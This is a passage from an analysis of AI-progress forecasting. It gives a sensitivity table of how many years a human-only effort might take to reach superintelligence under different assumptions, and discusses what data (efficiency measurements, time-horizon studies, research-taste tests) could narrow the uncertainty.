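The table changes one input at a time in the simplest human-only calculation. The starting case uses Greenblatt's distance of 8.3 OOMs and assumes efficiency triples in the first year. Efficiency gains then either stay steady or slow down with a β of 0.5, which is close to the estimate from chess software. The last column adds training compute that grows fivefold a year.

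| Input changed | Range | Years: steady gains, fixed compute | Years: slowing gains, fixed compute | Years: slowing gains, growing compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17 | 25,700 | 9.6 |
| How quickly ideas get harder to find (β) | 0.3 to 1 | – | 930 to 180 million | 9.0 to 10.3 |
| Distance to ASI | 2.5 to 10 OOMs | 5.2 to 21 | 31 to 182,000 | 2.5 to 11.8 |
| Initial yearly gain in efficiency | 50× to 2× | 4.9 to 28 | 7,200 to 41,000 | 8.3 to 10.0 |
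| AI's help hidden in the measured rate | 1.2× to 2.1× | 21 to 37 | 31,500 to 55,000 | 9.8 to 10.3 |

The range for β comes from Kwa's model. The shortest distance is for AI that improves as quickly as it did at Go, and the longest is the sum of Davidson and Houlden's estimates, which start from a somewhat weaker AI. The efficiency range is Ho's 80% interval for Epoch AI. The last row uses the speed-ups implied by METR's assessment, and applies only to someone who measured the threefold rate in late 2026 and mistook it for the human rate.

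With fixed compute and slowing gains, β has by far the largest effect on the forecast, followed by the distance. The rate of efficiency gains, which researchers have studied most, changes the forecast by less than a factor of six. It has the largest effect only if gains stay steady, which a company with frozen staff and hardware has little reason to expect.

If training compute keeps growing, the distance is the only input in the table whose range changes the forecast by more than two years. That growth probably can't last, so a realistic human-only forecast lies between the last two columns. Its position between them depends largely on the forecaster's view of chip supply and investment.

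### What better data could settle

The rate of efficiency gains is the easiest input to estimate more accurately. Companies know how much compute they used for each model, and could train old and new designs at several sizes to see which gains depend on scale. AI's share of recent progress is harder to measure, but Kwa suggests randomised trials, records of how programmers use AI, and comparisons of older and newer models on the same work. Kokotajlo would like a careful study of programmers' speed every six months, which would give forecasters a trend to extrapolate.

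Time horizons may become less useful when forecasters need them most. The doublings that would show whether the curve bends upward are also the most expensive to measure, because longer tasks cost more to design and to test on people. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have largely given up measuring horizons by 2027.

To estimate β precisely, researchers need cases in which effort falls or stays flat, such as a team that keeps working after losing part of its computing budget. A company could arrange this deliberately, but its progress would slow during the test.

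Data can reduce part of the uncertainty about how far away ASI is. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research's tests of research taste, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. In response, Lifland raised the estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. More tests like this could show how long AI takes to get from the level of the median researcher to that of the best, which is the measurement that would most help AI 2027's method.

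Forecasters still have to rely on judgement about AI progress beyond the level of the best human researcher. For example, AI 2027 includes a guess about how much more an AI that excels at AI research would have to improve to excel in every other field, and no test of present models can show whether that guess is correct.
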